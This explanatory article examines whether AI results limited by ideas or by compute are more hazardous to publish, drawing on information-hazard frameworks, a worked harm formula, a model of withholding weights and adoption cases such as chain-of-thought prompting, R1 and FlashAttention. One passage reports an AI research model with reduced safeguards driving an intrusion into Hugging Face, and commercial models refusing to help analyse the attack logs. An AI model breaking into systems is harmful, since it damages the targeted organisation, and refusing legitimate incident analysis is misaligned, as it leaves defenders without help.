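# Idea-limited and execution-limited AI results and the hazard of publishing them

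## What are idea-limited and execution-limited results?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) publish much of what they find, and most of this work harms nobody. But some of it could help people who mean harm, or speed up the building of systems that nobody yet knows how to control, so reviewers and laboratories sometimes have to decide whether a result should be published at all. One proposed rule of thumb is that a result almost anyone can use once they know the idea is riskier to publish than one that takes thousands of specialised chips and a skilled staff to repeat.

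Two papers lie near opposite ends of the range. The first, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), is near the idea-limited end. It added one sentence, "Let's think step by step", to questions for a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives (the prompt). The model wrote out some reasoning, and a second prompt containing that reasoning drew out a final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K. Kojima and colleagues found no gain on common-sense questions. The main model was a commercial OpenAI product, so any customer could try the sentence the same day. The trick is now obsolete because developers train models to reason at length unprompted.

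*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta train models on about 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI work. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. With that many GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes. In the usual setup, one failure stops every chip while the whole job restarts, which takes up to ten minutes and leaves eight minutes of work in every 18, or 44%. Meta's engineers instead ran many copies of the model side by side, each on thousands of GPUs, so that only the copy with the broken part had to restart. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised the share of time spent working to 80%.

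Earlier researchers had already explored the underlying idea, but the field lacked a way to make it work at this scale. The Meta team describes its communication protocol and the network that joins several data-centre buildings, and lists what broke and how often. Even with these details, a reader would need about 100,000 GPUs to repeat the result. Meta's engineers wrote that even they lacked the resources to rerun their restart measurements to filter out noise.

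The step-by-step sentence is an *idea-limited result*, meaning that a given reader can reuse it as soon as they learn the idea, with resources and skills they already have. Meta's training system is an *execution-limited result*, meaning that a given reader cannot reproduce it after reading about it, because they lack the computing power, data, staff or know-how. A reader's *bottleneck* is the scarcest thing they lack. The *execution barrier* is everything a reader needs, beyond reading a result, to reproduce it. It has a resource part (chips, money, data) and a know-how part (skill and unwritten detail). Computing power, or *compute*, matters so much in this field that researchers measure it, either in chips or in the number of arithmetic operations a training run takes.

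Whether a result is idea-limited or execution-limited depends on who is reading it and when. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that the company Arcee trained on 2,048 GPUs. Arcee's engineers handled failures by keeping spare machines ready and restarting fast, and Salpekar and colleagues found that ordinary restarts take up only 3 to 5% of the time even on 32,000 GPUs. Meta's paper is therefore of little use to Arcee, whose cluster is too small to have the problem, and a student without a cluster can't apply it at all. For the few companies that train on 100,000 GPUs or more, it may come close to being idea-limited. The step-by-step sentence would have been of little use to anybody in 2019, because no company yet sold access to a model large enough to benefit from it. It was cheap in 2022 because somebody else had already paid to train such a model.

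### What a paper can disclose

Researchers can usually publish part of a result without publishing all of it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list what AI researchers can choose to release: basic results and insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, proposed an eight-grade scale from a mere idea to a ready-made product. Five layers cover most cases: the fact that something works, the insight behind it, the full recipe, the code, and the trained weights.

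The smallest disclosure is that something works. This *existence proof* shows others that an attempt is worth the money, even if the method stays secret. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) gives the example of the nuclear bomb, where demonstrating that one is possible makes others more likely to succeed in building one. Meta's paper contains a smaller example. Its engineers report that letting copies of a model drop out and rejoin during training does no significant damage to the finished model. A rival who learned only that would know the approach was worth trying, though the evidence is weaker than the headline scale suggests because the team extrapolated from tests on 256 GPUs.

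Kojima and colleagues' insight fits in five words ("Let's think step by step"), and those words are nearly the whole result. Meta's insight also fits in a sentence (restart only the copy that broke), but knowing it gives a reader almost none of the benefit.

A recipe discloses much more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes the design of two models. The smaller, V4-Flash, has 43 layers and 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one fragment of text. The larger, V4-Pro, has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters. The report also gives the settings for each part of the attention mechanism, which the model uses to relate distant parts of a text to each other. A competent engineer could write down much of the architecture from the report, but training the model also takes a large computing cluster, a vast body of text and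 a good deal of know-how that such reports leave out.

That unwritten remainder is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain by practice or personal contact. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, trace it to scientists writing for their peers and leaving out what they assume everyone knows. Borrowing from the sociologist Harry Collins, they define it as the decisions that a given agent cannot settle from the paper alone but can settle with the code of related papers, the results of running the program, and the common practice of the field. Their definition depends on who is reproducing the result, just as the two labels depend on the reader. It excludes know-how that none of these sources would reveal, which may be considerable in very large training runs.

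Code closes part of the gap, because a program must include a decision on every choice that the prose left open. How much it closes varies, because, as Hagendorff points out, researchers may release code with or without comments and with or without the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training.

A model's weights are the parameters produced by training, so releasing them gives others the product of the training run. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running DeepSeek's smaller model on a single server with four older AMD accelerators. The server produced about 89 tokens (fragments of words) a second for one user, and about 1,327 a second in total for 64 users at once. Getting correct output and good speed from that hardware took engineering, but it did not require the cluster on which DeepSeek had trained the model.

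Because the weights are open, the people with that server could use V4-Flash, though they presumably could not have reproduced it. Somebody who wants to misuse a model only needs to use it, so a result can be execution-limited as research while its product is open to anyone with a suitable machine. This is also why the layers do not have a single order. Hagendorff ranks source code above trained models in availability, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe list trained networks after code. In an appendix, they explain that each element helps a different group. A strong insight helps highly capable groups that could not quite have found it themselves, code helps less capable ones, and weights help those who lack the money to train a model.

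### Information hazards and the two harms

Bostrom uses the term *information hazard* for any risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogues these hazards by the form in which the information is transferred and by the kind of harm that results. He explicitly leaves open how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

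Two of the forms Bostrom lists matter most here. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance that "a suitably prepared developer" needs. He also names an *attention hazard*, the risk of pointing people towards something potent that is already public, and a *template hazard*, which includes a competitor copying a firm's processes or organisation. The template hazard is closest to the know-how that a paper leaves out and that staff carry with them.

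Idea hazards do not reliably correspond to idea-limited results, or data hazards to execution-limited ones, because Bostrom classifies the information, while the labels describe what a reader lacks. The fission bomb was an idea hazard with respect to a few industrial states in the 1940s. For everyone else it was extremely execution-limited, because the idea was useless without fissile material, factories and physicists. Bostrom's phrase "suitably prepared" already implies this dependence on the reader, which the two labels make explicit. A data hazard may leave a reader with nothing more to supply. A file of trained weights, for example, is specific data, and it removes most of the barrier for its users.

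AI researchers deciding what to publish have two kinds of damage to consider. One is misuse by outsiders, which corresponds roughly to Bostrom's *enemy hazard*, the danger that an opponent grows stronger by obtaining information. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who used artificial speech to fake a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The other is speeding up the leading developers, which is closer to Bostrom's *development hazard*, where progress in a field of knowledge creates capabilities with bad consequences even if nobody in particular is an enemy. His discussion of military research connects the two. If a country far ahead of its rivals hurries out new generations of weapons, and its secrets leak as fast as it innovates, it may not extend its lead and may simply bring everyone sooner to a more destructive level. Researchers who worry about speeding up AI have a similar fear,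 and expect safety work to fall behind.

The leading companies are called *frontier developers*. California's Senate Bill 53 gave the term a legal definition in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later adjustments. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, and a *large* frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. The legislators thus based both definitions on resources. They also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which suggests they doubted how long a compute threshold would be adequate.

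Both harms enter into *publication hazard*, which is the harm to be expected if a result appears, minus the harm to be expected if it does not:

publication hazard = E[harm | published] − E[harm | withheld]

where E stands for the expected amount. The subtraction matters because dangerous people may obtain the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this *counterfactual possession*, and the more probable it is, the less a paper adds. The quantity can also be negative, when a paper helps defenders more than attackers. California's legislators made a similar deduction for a different purpose: their definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information from a model that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially the same form.

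### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the case for treating idea-limited results as the more hazardous ones runs as follows.

1. A published result does harm only through somebody who is able to use it.
2. Publishing an idea-limited result gives that ability to many people who lacked it, because the idea was all that they were missing.
3. Publishing an execution-limited result gives it to few, because most readers still lack the chips, data, staff or know-how afterwards.
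4. Other things being equal, then, the idea-limited result carries the greater publication hazard, and reviewers should weigh the bottleneck before they decide.

"Idea-limited" and "execution-limited" are not standard terms; the closest established one is *sufficiency*, from Shevlane and Dafoe. At one extreme, a publication contains everything a harmful act requires; at the other, using it takes substantial resources and complementary knowledge. They treat sufficiency as one part of *absorption and application capacity*, a reader's ability to understand published research and apply it, which also depends on whether potential attackers read and follow such research. Hagendorff says that the harder a capability is to reproduce, the more talent and resources it requires, and the less likely abuse becomes. But he also says that reproduction is getting easier, because ready-made software keeps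 lowering the skill required.

Harm from misuse almost by definition requires a capable user. It is less certain that an idea-limited paper creates *many* such users, since an idea simple enough for anyone to apply may also be simple enough for many people to find without the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication has the greatest effect on actors in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a result but could not have discovered it.

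The assumption that a result does less harm when fewer people can use it is also disputable. It holds if users are roughly alike, but one well-equipped government or company might do more damage with an execution-limited result than a thousand amateurs with an idea-limited one. If the worry is the pace of the leading developers, it is little reassurance that few readers can act on a paper like Meta's, because those few are the leading developers.

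## How does the bottleneck change the harm a paper can do?

How much harm a paper adds depends on how many readers can use its result, what they could have done without it, how much damage each of them can do, and whether other readers can use it to protect people. Shevlane and Dafoe set out most of these factors in 2020, a year after OpenAI held back the largest versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Their framework covers deliberate misuse but leaves out careless use, wider effects such as military instability, and the ordinary benefits of science, so they regard it as one input to a decision about publishing.

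### What attackers gain

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would get the knowledge even if it were not published. Attackers with enough expertise and resources may discover it themselves, and they may share it, so one discovery can serve many of them. In AI, a fair range of groups could rebuild a program or a model from a paper, but perhaps very few outside the research community could have had the original insight. Publishing the insight therefore gives these groups knowledge they could not easily have got otherwise. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers. A state that employs its own AI researchers may not need published papers, but many other groups have less talent and compute.

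Attackers must also absorb what they read, which depends partly on how much researchers disclose, where, and in what form. In the framework, the bottleneck affects sufficiency, which can change after publication. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that even a paper without code or tools often prompts further work that lowers the barrier, so a result that is execution-limited at publication may not stay so.

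The remaining factor is *transferability*, meaning how readily defensive knowledge turns into a better attack, or the reverse. An attacker can learn from a detector's design what to avoid. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to write fake news so that others could study the threat. When the team ran Grover's articles through a detector and kept only those it missed, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. So for a reader who already has a text generator, a paper about a detector may be idea-limited in a way its authors did not intend.

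These factors set the two edges of the Goldilocks zone. Shevlane and Dafoe plot a publication's effect against the actor's capability, and the curve rises at the lower edge and falls at the upper one. In their "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have produced the knowledge, so even very capable actors gain from it and the curve no longer falls. In the "script kiddie" case (slang for an unskilled hacker who runs other people's programs), the knowledge takes almost no skill to apply, so the zone extends down to the weakest actors. Working code for exploiting a software flaw can be like this.

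The bottleneck sets only the lower edge of the zone. The upper edge depends on how hard the result was to find. Publishing a result that is hard to find and easy to apply helps nearly everyone who wants to misuse it. Execution-limited results usually have a narrow zone, because a group with the chips and staff to repeat one can often think of it too, but the few actors inside that zone are powerful.

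### What defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders would have found the insight without the paper and whether they can absorb it. A large platform such as Facebook employs many AI researchers and may be the most likely to find a relevant insight on its own. A paper can also alert defenders to a danger, but this helps only if they had not already noticed it. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many people will work on a solution once the paper appears, whether a good solution exists, and how much it costs to put in place everywhere.

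Two of their examples, both close to idea-limited, show how much it matters whether an attack is hard to defend against when knowledge is most of what an attacker lacks. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and may reach users automatically over the internet. Publishing the flaw therefore often improves security, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare. In 2003, a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. He knew of no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and owners around the world would have had to change their locks by hand.

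Uranium enrichment is at the execution-limited end, because a centrifuge design is useless without an industrial programme. Shevlane and Dafoe nevertheless argue that publishing enrichment research in the 1960s would have increased the ability of India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities. No adequate defence against nuclear bombs exists, and a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker. Such a paper would have been dangerous even though very few states could have used it.

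Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI research tends to favour attackers more than software research does. Many AI attacks exploit ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are much harder to change than code. Detecting artificial voices might require monitoring calls and using a lot of computing power, and might flag innocent conversations. They conclude that publication will make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They call their analysis preliminary, and it rests on reasoning and examples rather than measurements.

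### Adding up the harm

A simple formula brings the attackers' side together. It comes from no published source, and its purpose is to make the assumptions visible:

added harm = Σ n · m · h · (p − q)

The sum runs over the groups that might get hold of a result. For each group, n is its size, m is the share of members who would misuse the result, and h is the harm each misuser does. The chance that a member can use the result is p after publication and q without it. Each group's term is its contribution to publication hazard, before subtracting any benefit to defenders. Absorption capacity determines p, and counterfactual possession determines q. The difference p − q is large for a group in the Goldilocks zone.

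As an invented example, suppose there are 5 large laboratories, each with a 10% chance of misusing a result, 200 well-funded groups, each with a 1% chance, and a million individuals, each with a 0.01% chance. The expected number of misusers, n·m, is then 0.5, 2 and 100. A laboratory that misuses the result does 1,000 units of harm, a funded group 50 and an individual 1. The table compares a prompting trick, like the step-by-step sentence, with a scaling paper, like Meta's account of training on 100,000 GPUs.

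| Group | n·m | h | Trick: p − q | Trick: added harm | Scaling paper: p − q | Scaling paper: added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.35 | 175 | 0.20 | 100 |
| Funded groups | 2 | 50 | 0.60 | 60 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Individuals | 100 | 1 | 0.45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 280 | | 105 |

The trick helps funded groups most, because a laboratory might well have thought of it anyway and many individuals will never hear of it. The scaling paper is useful to some laboratories and hardly anyone else.

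The trick adds about 46 capable misusers, n·m·(p − q), and the scaling paper adds 0.2, a ratio of more than 200 to 1. The trick also does more harm, which is consistent with the argument for weighing the bottleneck, but the ratio is less than three to one, at 280 units against 105. Laboratories account for 175 of the trick's 280 units and 100 of the scaling paper's 105, so the number of capable misusers a paper adds is a poor measure of its harm.

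Small changes can undo the ranking. If the laboratories would have found the trick without the paper, their p − q is zero and the trick's total drops to 105, level with the scaling paper. If the scaling paper raised the laboratories' chances by 0.55 instead of 0.20, its total would be 280. The comparison depends mostly on how much each paper raises the five laboratories' chances, which a reviewer can't tell just from knowing that a result is idea-limited.

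Publishing an obvious idea adds little harm, however easy the idea is to use. Suppose everybody can use it once it is in print (p = 1), but 95% of each group would have thought of it without the paper (q = 0.95). Publishing it then adds 35 units of harm, a third of what the scaling paper adds, even though it adds about five capable misusers and the scaling paper adds 0.2.

The formula keeps m fixed, although an easy trick may tempt people who would never have attempted anything difficult. It also assumes that harms add up and keeps p and q fixed, though both may rise as AI agents improve. Readers who worry about speeding up the leading developers need a different m for the laboratories, because on that view a laboratory does harm simply by using the result in its normal work. Setting that m to 1 and changing nothing else gives 1,855 for the trick and 1,005 for the scaling paper, so the bottleneck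 matters even less. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest a similar extension of their framework, from attackers to people who use a technology negligently or put other goals ahead of its risks.

### Who does withholding delay?

Without the paper, attackers keep looking for other ways to get the same capability, so q grows with time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this search, but for the release of a trained model's weights rather than the publication of a paper, and its inputs are illustrative.

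In the model, a laboratory has a system that is useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory restricts access, sophisticated adversaries and scattered defenders each look for a substitute. They may build their own, steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign release. Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years and its chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release closes that gap, and the capability it adds for a group at time t is therefore

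u · e^(−λt)

where u stands for how useful the capability is to that group. In the terms of the earlier formula, release makes p equal to 1, while q is 1 − e^(−λt).

Commey assumes that adversaries find substitutes for the restricted weights at a baseline rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, an adversary has a 61% chance of holding a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. Releasing the weights at the start would have raised the adversary's chance of access by 39 percentage points and the defender's by 50. Withholding gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do, a result Commey calls *access inversion*.

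Access inversion does not settle whether to release. If adversaries are slow (a rate of 0.2) and defenders fast (1.5), release adds 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders after one year. Even when adversaries are four times as fast as defenders, release can help adversaries more if the capability is five times as useful to them. Opportunistic misusers, like the individuals in the invented example, have almost no other route to the capability, so they gain nearly all of it from release.

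Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a period of access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with built-in safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Over 2,048 combinations of inputs, safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6%, the defender-first period in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. The direction of the effects is more informative than the shares themselves. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell from 25.3% to 12.9% as the adversaries' search went from the slowest quarter of its range to the fastest. In this model,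 then, restricting access helps most when there are many weak misusers and strong adversaries are slow to find a way around the restriction.

A head start helps defenders little if they are slow to use it. In one of Commey's worked cases, defenders take two years on average to deploy their protection, and adversaries take three months to find a substitute. A head start then succeeds about 11% of the time, whether it lasts one year or has no limit.

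Commey describes a case in which restrictions hindered a defender. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had to reconstruct how an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. It first tried commercial models, which refused to process the real attack commands. It then used GLM 5.2, an open model that it ran itself, to finish analyzing more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI later identified one of its own internal research models, running with reduced safeguards, as the main driver of the intrusion. Commey does not conclude that releasing weights would have prevented the attack, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen.

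Applied to papers, Commey's model suggests that withholding an execution-limited result would often delay few people, and not for long. The readers who could use such a result are well equipped and tend to have other ways to get it, such as hiring people who know the work. Withholding an idea-limited result would delay individuals and defenders who lack money for longer. But the model assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, which fits papers badly because a second paper with the same idea would give it to everyone on the same day.

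### How much should researchers keep private?

Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, takes the most restrictive position, that basically all AI ideas and research are potentially dangerous to spread. Leake argues that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) is considerably harder to build if it must be aligned with human interests, and that many more people, with far more money and equipment, are working towards the easier, unaligned kind. Leake concludes that anything published about AI is likely to help them more than it helps those working on alignment. In terms of the formula, this position requires p − q to be well above zero for nearly every idea, because otherwise withholding the idea would prevent little harm.

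Evidence from people who have tried secrecy suggests that the delay it gains is often close to zero. The forum thread *the problem with infohazards as a concept linkpost* discusses an essay by a former researcher at the AI company Conjecture, who had often heard colleagues call an idea "super infohazardous", only to find that it had been in the public literature for years, with mixed evidence that it worked. One participant in the thread, who disclaimed any inside knowledge, understood that some people at Conjecture had thought of chain-of-thought prompting, the technique behind the step-by-step sentence, and had kept it secret shortly before others published it. That is hearsay, but if it is true, the secrecy gained very little time.

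Secrecy also slows the people it is supposed to help. Suppose ten researchers work on making AI more capable for every one who works on making it safe, and all are equally good. If every safety researcher changed sides, work on capabilities would speed up by about a tenth. If they stayed but worked at half speed because they could no longer read one another's work, safety research would lose half its output. A single published safety result is unlikely to help developers as much as a researcher's whole career spent on capabilities would. The argument is weaker if a few exceptional ideas account for most progress, because the average is then a poor guide to how much one of those ideas would help.

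Participants in *the problem with infohazards as a concept linkpost* tried to identify such ideas by asking whether anyone else had been close. The inventors of the transistor at Bell Labs worried that a university laboratory would beat them to the patent, which suggests that the transistor would soon have appeared without them. Claude Shannon's information theory, also from Bell Labs, seems to have had no near rival. One participant argued that most engineers had not seen a problem to solve, and pointed out that the first efficient error-correcting code, in 1950, came from Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon. Another replied that digital computers had only just made such codes useful, so others would soon have found them. People can dispute the results of this historical test even with decades of hindsight, but a researcher who fears being scooped has good evidence that q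 is high.

The essay's rule would permit secrecy only when there is strong evidence that an idea advances capabilities more than a typical conference paper, works at scale, is not already reasonably well known, and has no particular benefit for safety. A contributor to *the problem with infohazards as a concept linkpost* objected to the requirement that the idea work at scale. In a world with aeroplanes but no rockets, early rockets would not fly until somebody had invented the fuel and the other parts, yet each part would still be progress. This contributor believed the most hazardous AI work might be theoretical neuroscience by obscure researchers whose models do nothing impressive.

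A paper that does little harm on its own can still help complete a dangerous capability. Suppose the capability needs five published results and does 100 units of harm once all five are out. Judged one at a time, the first four papers add no harm and the fifth adds all 100 units, so a reviewer who assesses each paper separately will approve the first four. But if a laboratory already holds four of the results privately, the first paper published may supply the one it lacks. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend assessing a paper by the family of models and methods likely to follow from it. For example, GPT-2's text was hard to direct, which led some people to argue that it could not automate disinformation, but later models that took in details such as an article's title had already begun to remove that weakness.

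The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), warns that a mere rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI-powered effort on it before the original project has had time to develop. He fears that researchers will stop sharing promising directions, which would do lasting damage to the field. AI research may be less exposed than mathematics, because testing an idea about training large models takes a lot of compute, but the same thing could happen with ideas that a small experiment can test.

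The most common reason for publishing a harmful result is that somebody else will. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this reason from their framework and ask researchers to consider instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten teams are about to reach the same harmful result, each can reason that its own silence would change nothing, so all ten publish and none of them counts the harm. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule makes good sense where the teams could reach an agreement, as the few companies able to train on 100,000 GPUs perhaps could. It is harder to follow for an idea that thousands of students might have, because a team that stays silent alone loses the credit and may delay the result by only a few weeks.

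They also exclude the related argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature. This exclusion is harder to defend, because a decision about future papers cannot withdraw those already in print. If any competent reader can assemble a result from published work, q is high whatever the field decides.

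## Which published ideas were taken up within weeks?

If most readers lack only the idea behind a result, outside groups should start using it soon after publication. The *adoption lag*, the time from publication to the first documented use by an outside group, is therefore a rough check on whether a result was idea-limited for its readers. Three well-known cases from 2022 and 2025 had short lags, though only one clearly took weeks rather than months.

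### Chain-of-thought prompting

At the start of 2022, large language models still did badly on word problems that take several steps. Users commonly put a few solved examples before the question, each with only its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), all at Google, included the working as well. They wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight on four of their five sets of word problems. Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of the GSM8K problems with answer-only examples and 56.9% with worked ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 had reached 55%, but only after further training on such problems and with a second model to check its answers.

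Chain-of-thought prompting takes almost no skill. Two other members of Wei's team wrote their own versions of the reasoning, and every version beat ordinary examples by a large margin. The team also found that the useful part was reasoning in words, placed before the answer. A row of dots in place of the reasoning did no better than ordinary examples, and neither did reasoning placed after the answer. An equation alone helped little on GSM8K.

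The method improved scores only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored worse than they did without it. Outsiders could rent a model of that size from OpenAI, and Kojima and colleagues ran their experiments on OpenAI's service in April and May 2022, about three months after Wei's paper. Using Wei's eight examples, they raised an OpenAI model's GSM8K score from 15.6% to 48.7%. Their own five-word sentence, with no examples, produced most of that gain. One of the team, Shixiang Shane Gu, worked in the same Google division as Wei, so this was not fully an outside use. It is hard to date when outsiders first used the five-word sentence, because customers' prompts leave no public record.

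Other researchers had come close to chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues cite 2017 work that trained models from scratch to write out intermediate steps. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a December 2022 survey, describes an earlier method called "scratchpads" that also had models write down intermediate computations. The survey lists several variants of chain-of-thought prompting that had appeared by then, including one for science questions that combine text with other media.

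### The R1 recipe

In January 2025, DeepSeek's researchers described how to get a model to reason at length through training, without showing it any human reasoning. OpenAI's earlier model o1 had served as an existence proof. The recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. The researchers pose a question whose answer a program can check and have the model write 16 answers. The program gives one reward for a correct answer and another, equally weighted, for the required format. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

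A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely, but limits how much the model can change at each step. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each correct answer gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question.

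DeepSeek repeated this on a base model with 671 billion parameters for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Few outsiders could have afforded that run, but the recipe also works on a small model.

The first outside use came within a few weeks. In the week after R1 wiped about a trillion dollars off American technology shares, The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported a claim by researchers at Berkeley. The headline overstated the result. Jiayi Pan, the doctoral student who led the work, wrote that they had reproduced R1-Zero, the version trained only by this recipe, "in the CountDown game", a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The team had shown cheaply that the recipe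 works on one kind of problem, but had not rebuilt DeepSeek's chatbot.

By March 2025, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had tested the recipe much more broadly, on ten open base models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, using about 8,000 school and competition problems for each. Average scores on six mathematics tests rose for all ten, by between 9 and 22 percentage points. The largest model went from 45.9% to 61.9%, but its AIME score reached only 36.7%, less than half of DeepSeek's. Three of the smaller models still solved no AIME problems, and one of them wrote incoherent text in mixed languages as its answers grew longer. The outsiders reproduced the improvement from training, but at a much lower level of ability.

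Zeng and colleagues also had to work out details for small models that DeepSeek's description left open. The recipe failed when the problems were too hard for the model, as one would expect from the formula if nearly every group contains only wrong answers. Rewarding a fixed format held back models that were poor at following instructions, so the team rewarded only correct answers. Outsiders had worked out and published this missing know-how within about two months.

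Other groups trained smaller models on R1's solutions to problems, a method called *distillation*. Anyone with enough hardware could do this because DeepSeek had released R1's trained weights. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) compares the results. DeepSeek's own distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, and two outside projects, AM and Light-R1, scored 72.7% and 73.0% with models of the same size. DeepSeek used 800,000 training examples, which it kept private, while Light-R1 used about 79,000. Another project, LIMO, used only 817 and scored 57.1%.

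These scores call for some caution because, of the projects compared, only Light-R1 and LIMO reported a proper check that test problems were not in the training data. Zhang and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that DeepSeek had not released its training data or many of the settings needed to repeat the full result. (The current text of *DeepSeek-R1* does give the learning rate, the number of answers per question and several other settings.) The full training run therefore remained execution-limited, even though the recipe spread quickly and the released weights gave others the finished ability.

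### FlashAttention

The attention mechanism compares every token in a text with every other, so a text of N tokens produces an N × N table of numbers. Standard programs write this table to the GPU's main memory and read it back. Main memory is much larger than the memory on the chip itself, but slower. On Nvidia's A100, main memory moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second, while on-chip memory moves about 19 but holds only about 20 megabytes in total.

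*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids writing the full table of attention scores to slow memory. The program loads one block of the input into fast memory, computes that part of the table, adds its contribution to a running result and discards it. The softmax turns each row of scores into proportions that add up to one, so it seems to need the whole row at once. The program instead keeps the largest score so far and the running total for each row, and rescales them when the next block arrives. Training uses the table a second time, and the program recomputes it block by block instead of storing it. Traffic to the slow memory falls from the order of Nd + N² to the order of N²d²/M, where N is the number of tokens, d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and M is the size of the fast memory. The saving is large because d² is usually many times smaller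 than M.

The new program computes exactly the same result as standard attention. On GPT-2, it did 13% more arithmetic but moved 4.4 gigabytes through the slow memory instead of 40.3, and finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. Training a small GPT-2 on eight A100s took 2.7 days, compared with 4.7 days using Nvidia's Megatron-LM software and 9.5 days using Hugging Face's.

Dao and colleagues describe working in blocks and recomputing as well-established techniques, and their published algorithm is 16 lines long. Turning it into a fast program was still hard. They had to write in CUDA, Nvidia's low-level language for GPUs, and warned that each new variant "requires significant engineering effort" and might not work on another type of GPU. They started from existing code for Nvidia chips and thanked its programmer, Young-Jun Ko, for explaining it in depth, the kind of personal contact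 that passes on tacit knowledge. A reader with only the paper would have faced the same work, perhaps without the explanation.

FlashAttention's developers published their code, so others could adopt the method with very little work. *FlashAttention adoption*, a list that the developers compiled about six months after release, includes PyTorch (the library in which most AI researchers write their models), Megatron-LM, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. In November 2022, Nvidia and MosaicML used the method in MLPerf, an industry contest for training speed. Phil Tillet of OpenAI wrote a version in a simpler programming language, which shows that some readers could also rebuild the program themselves. The developers had an interest in making the list long. It is also incomplete and does not date most of the entries, so the first outside use may have come well before November.

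FlashAttention has since become easier to use. According to PyTorch, users with recent versions of PyTorch and FlashAttention can now turn on FlashAttention's fourth version by setting one option. The 2026 survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* still credits the original with running two to three times as fast as PyTorch's standard attention.

| Idea | What using it takes | Reported gain | First documented outside use | Adoption lag |
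|---|---|---|---|---|
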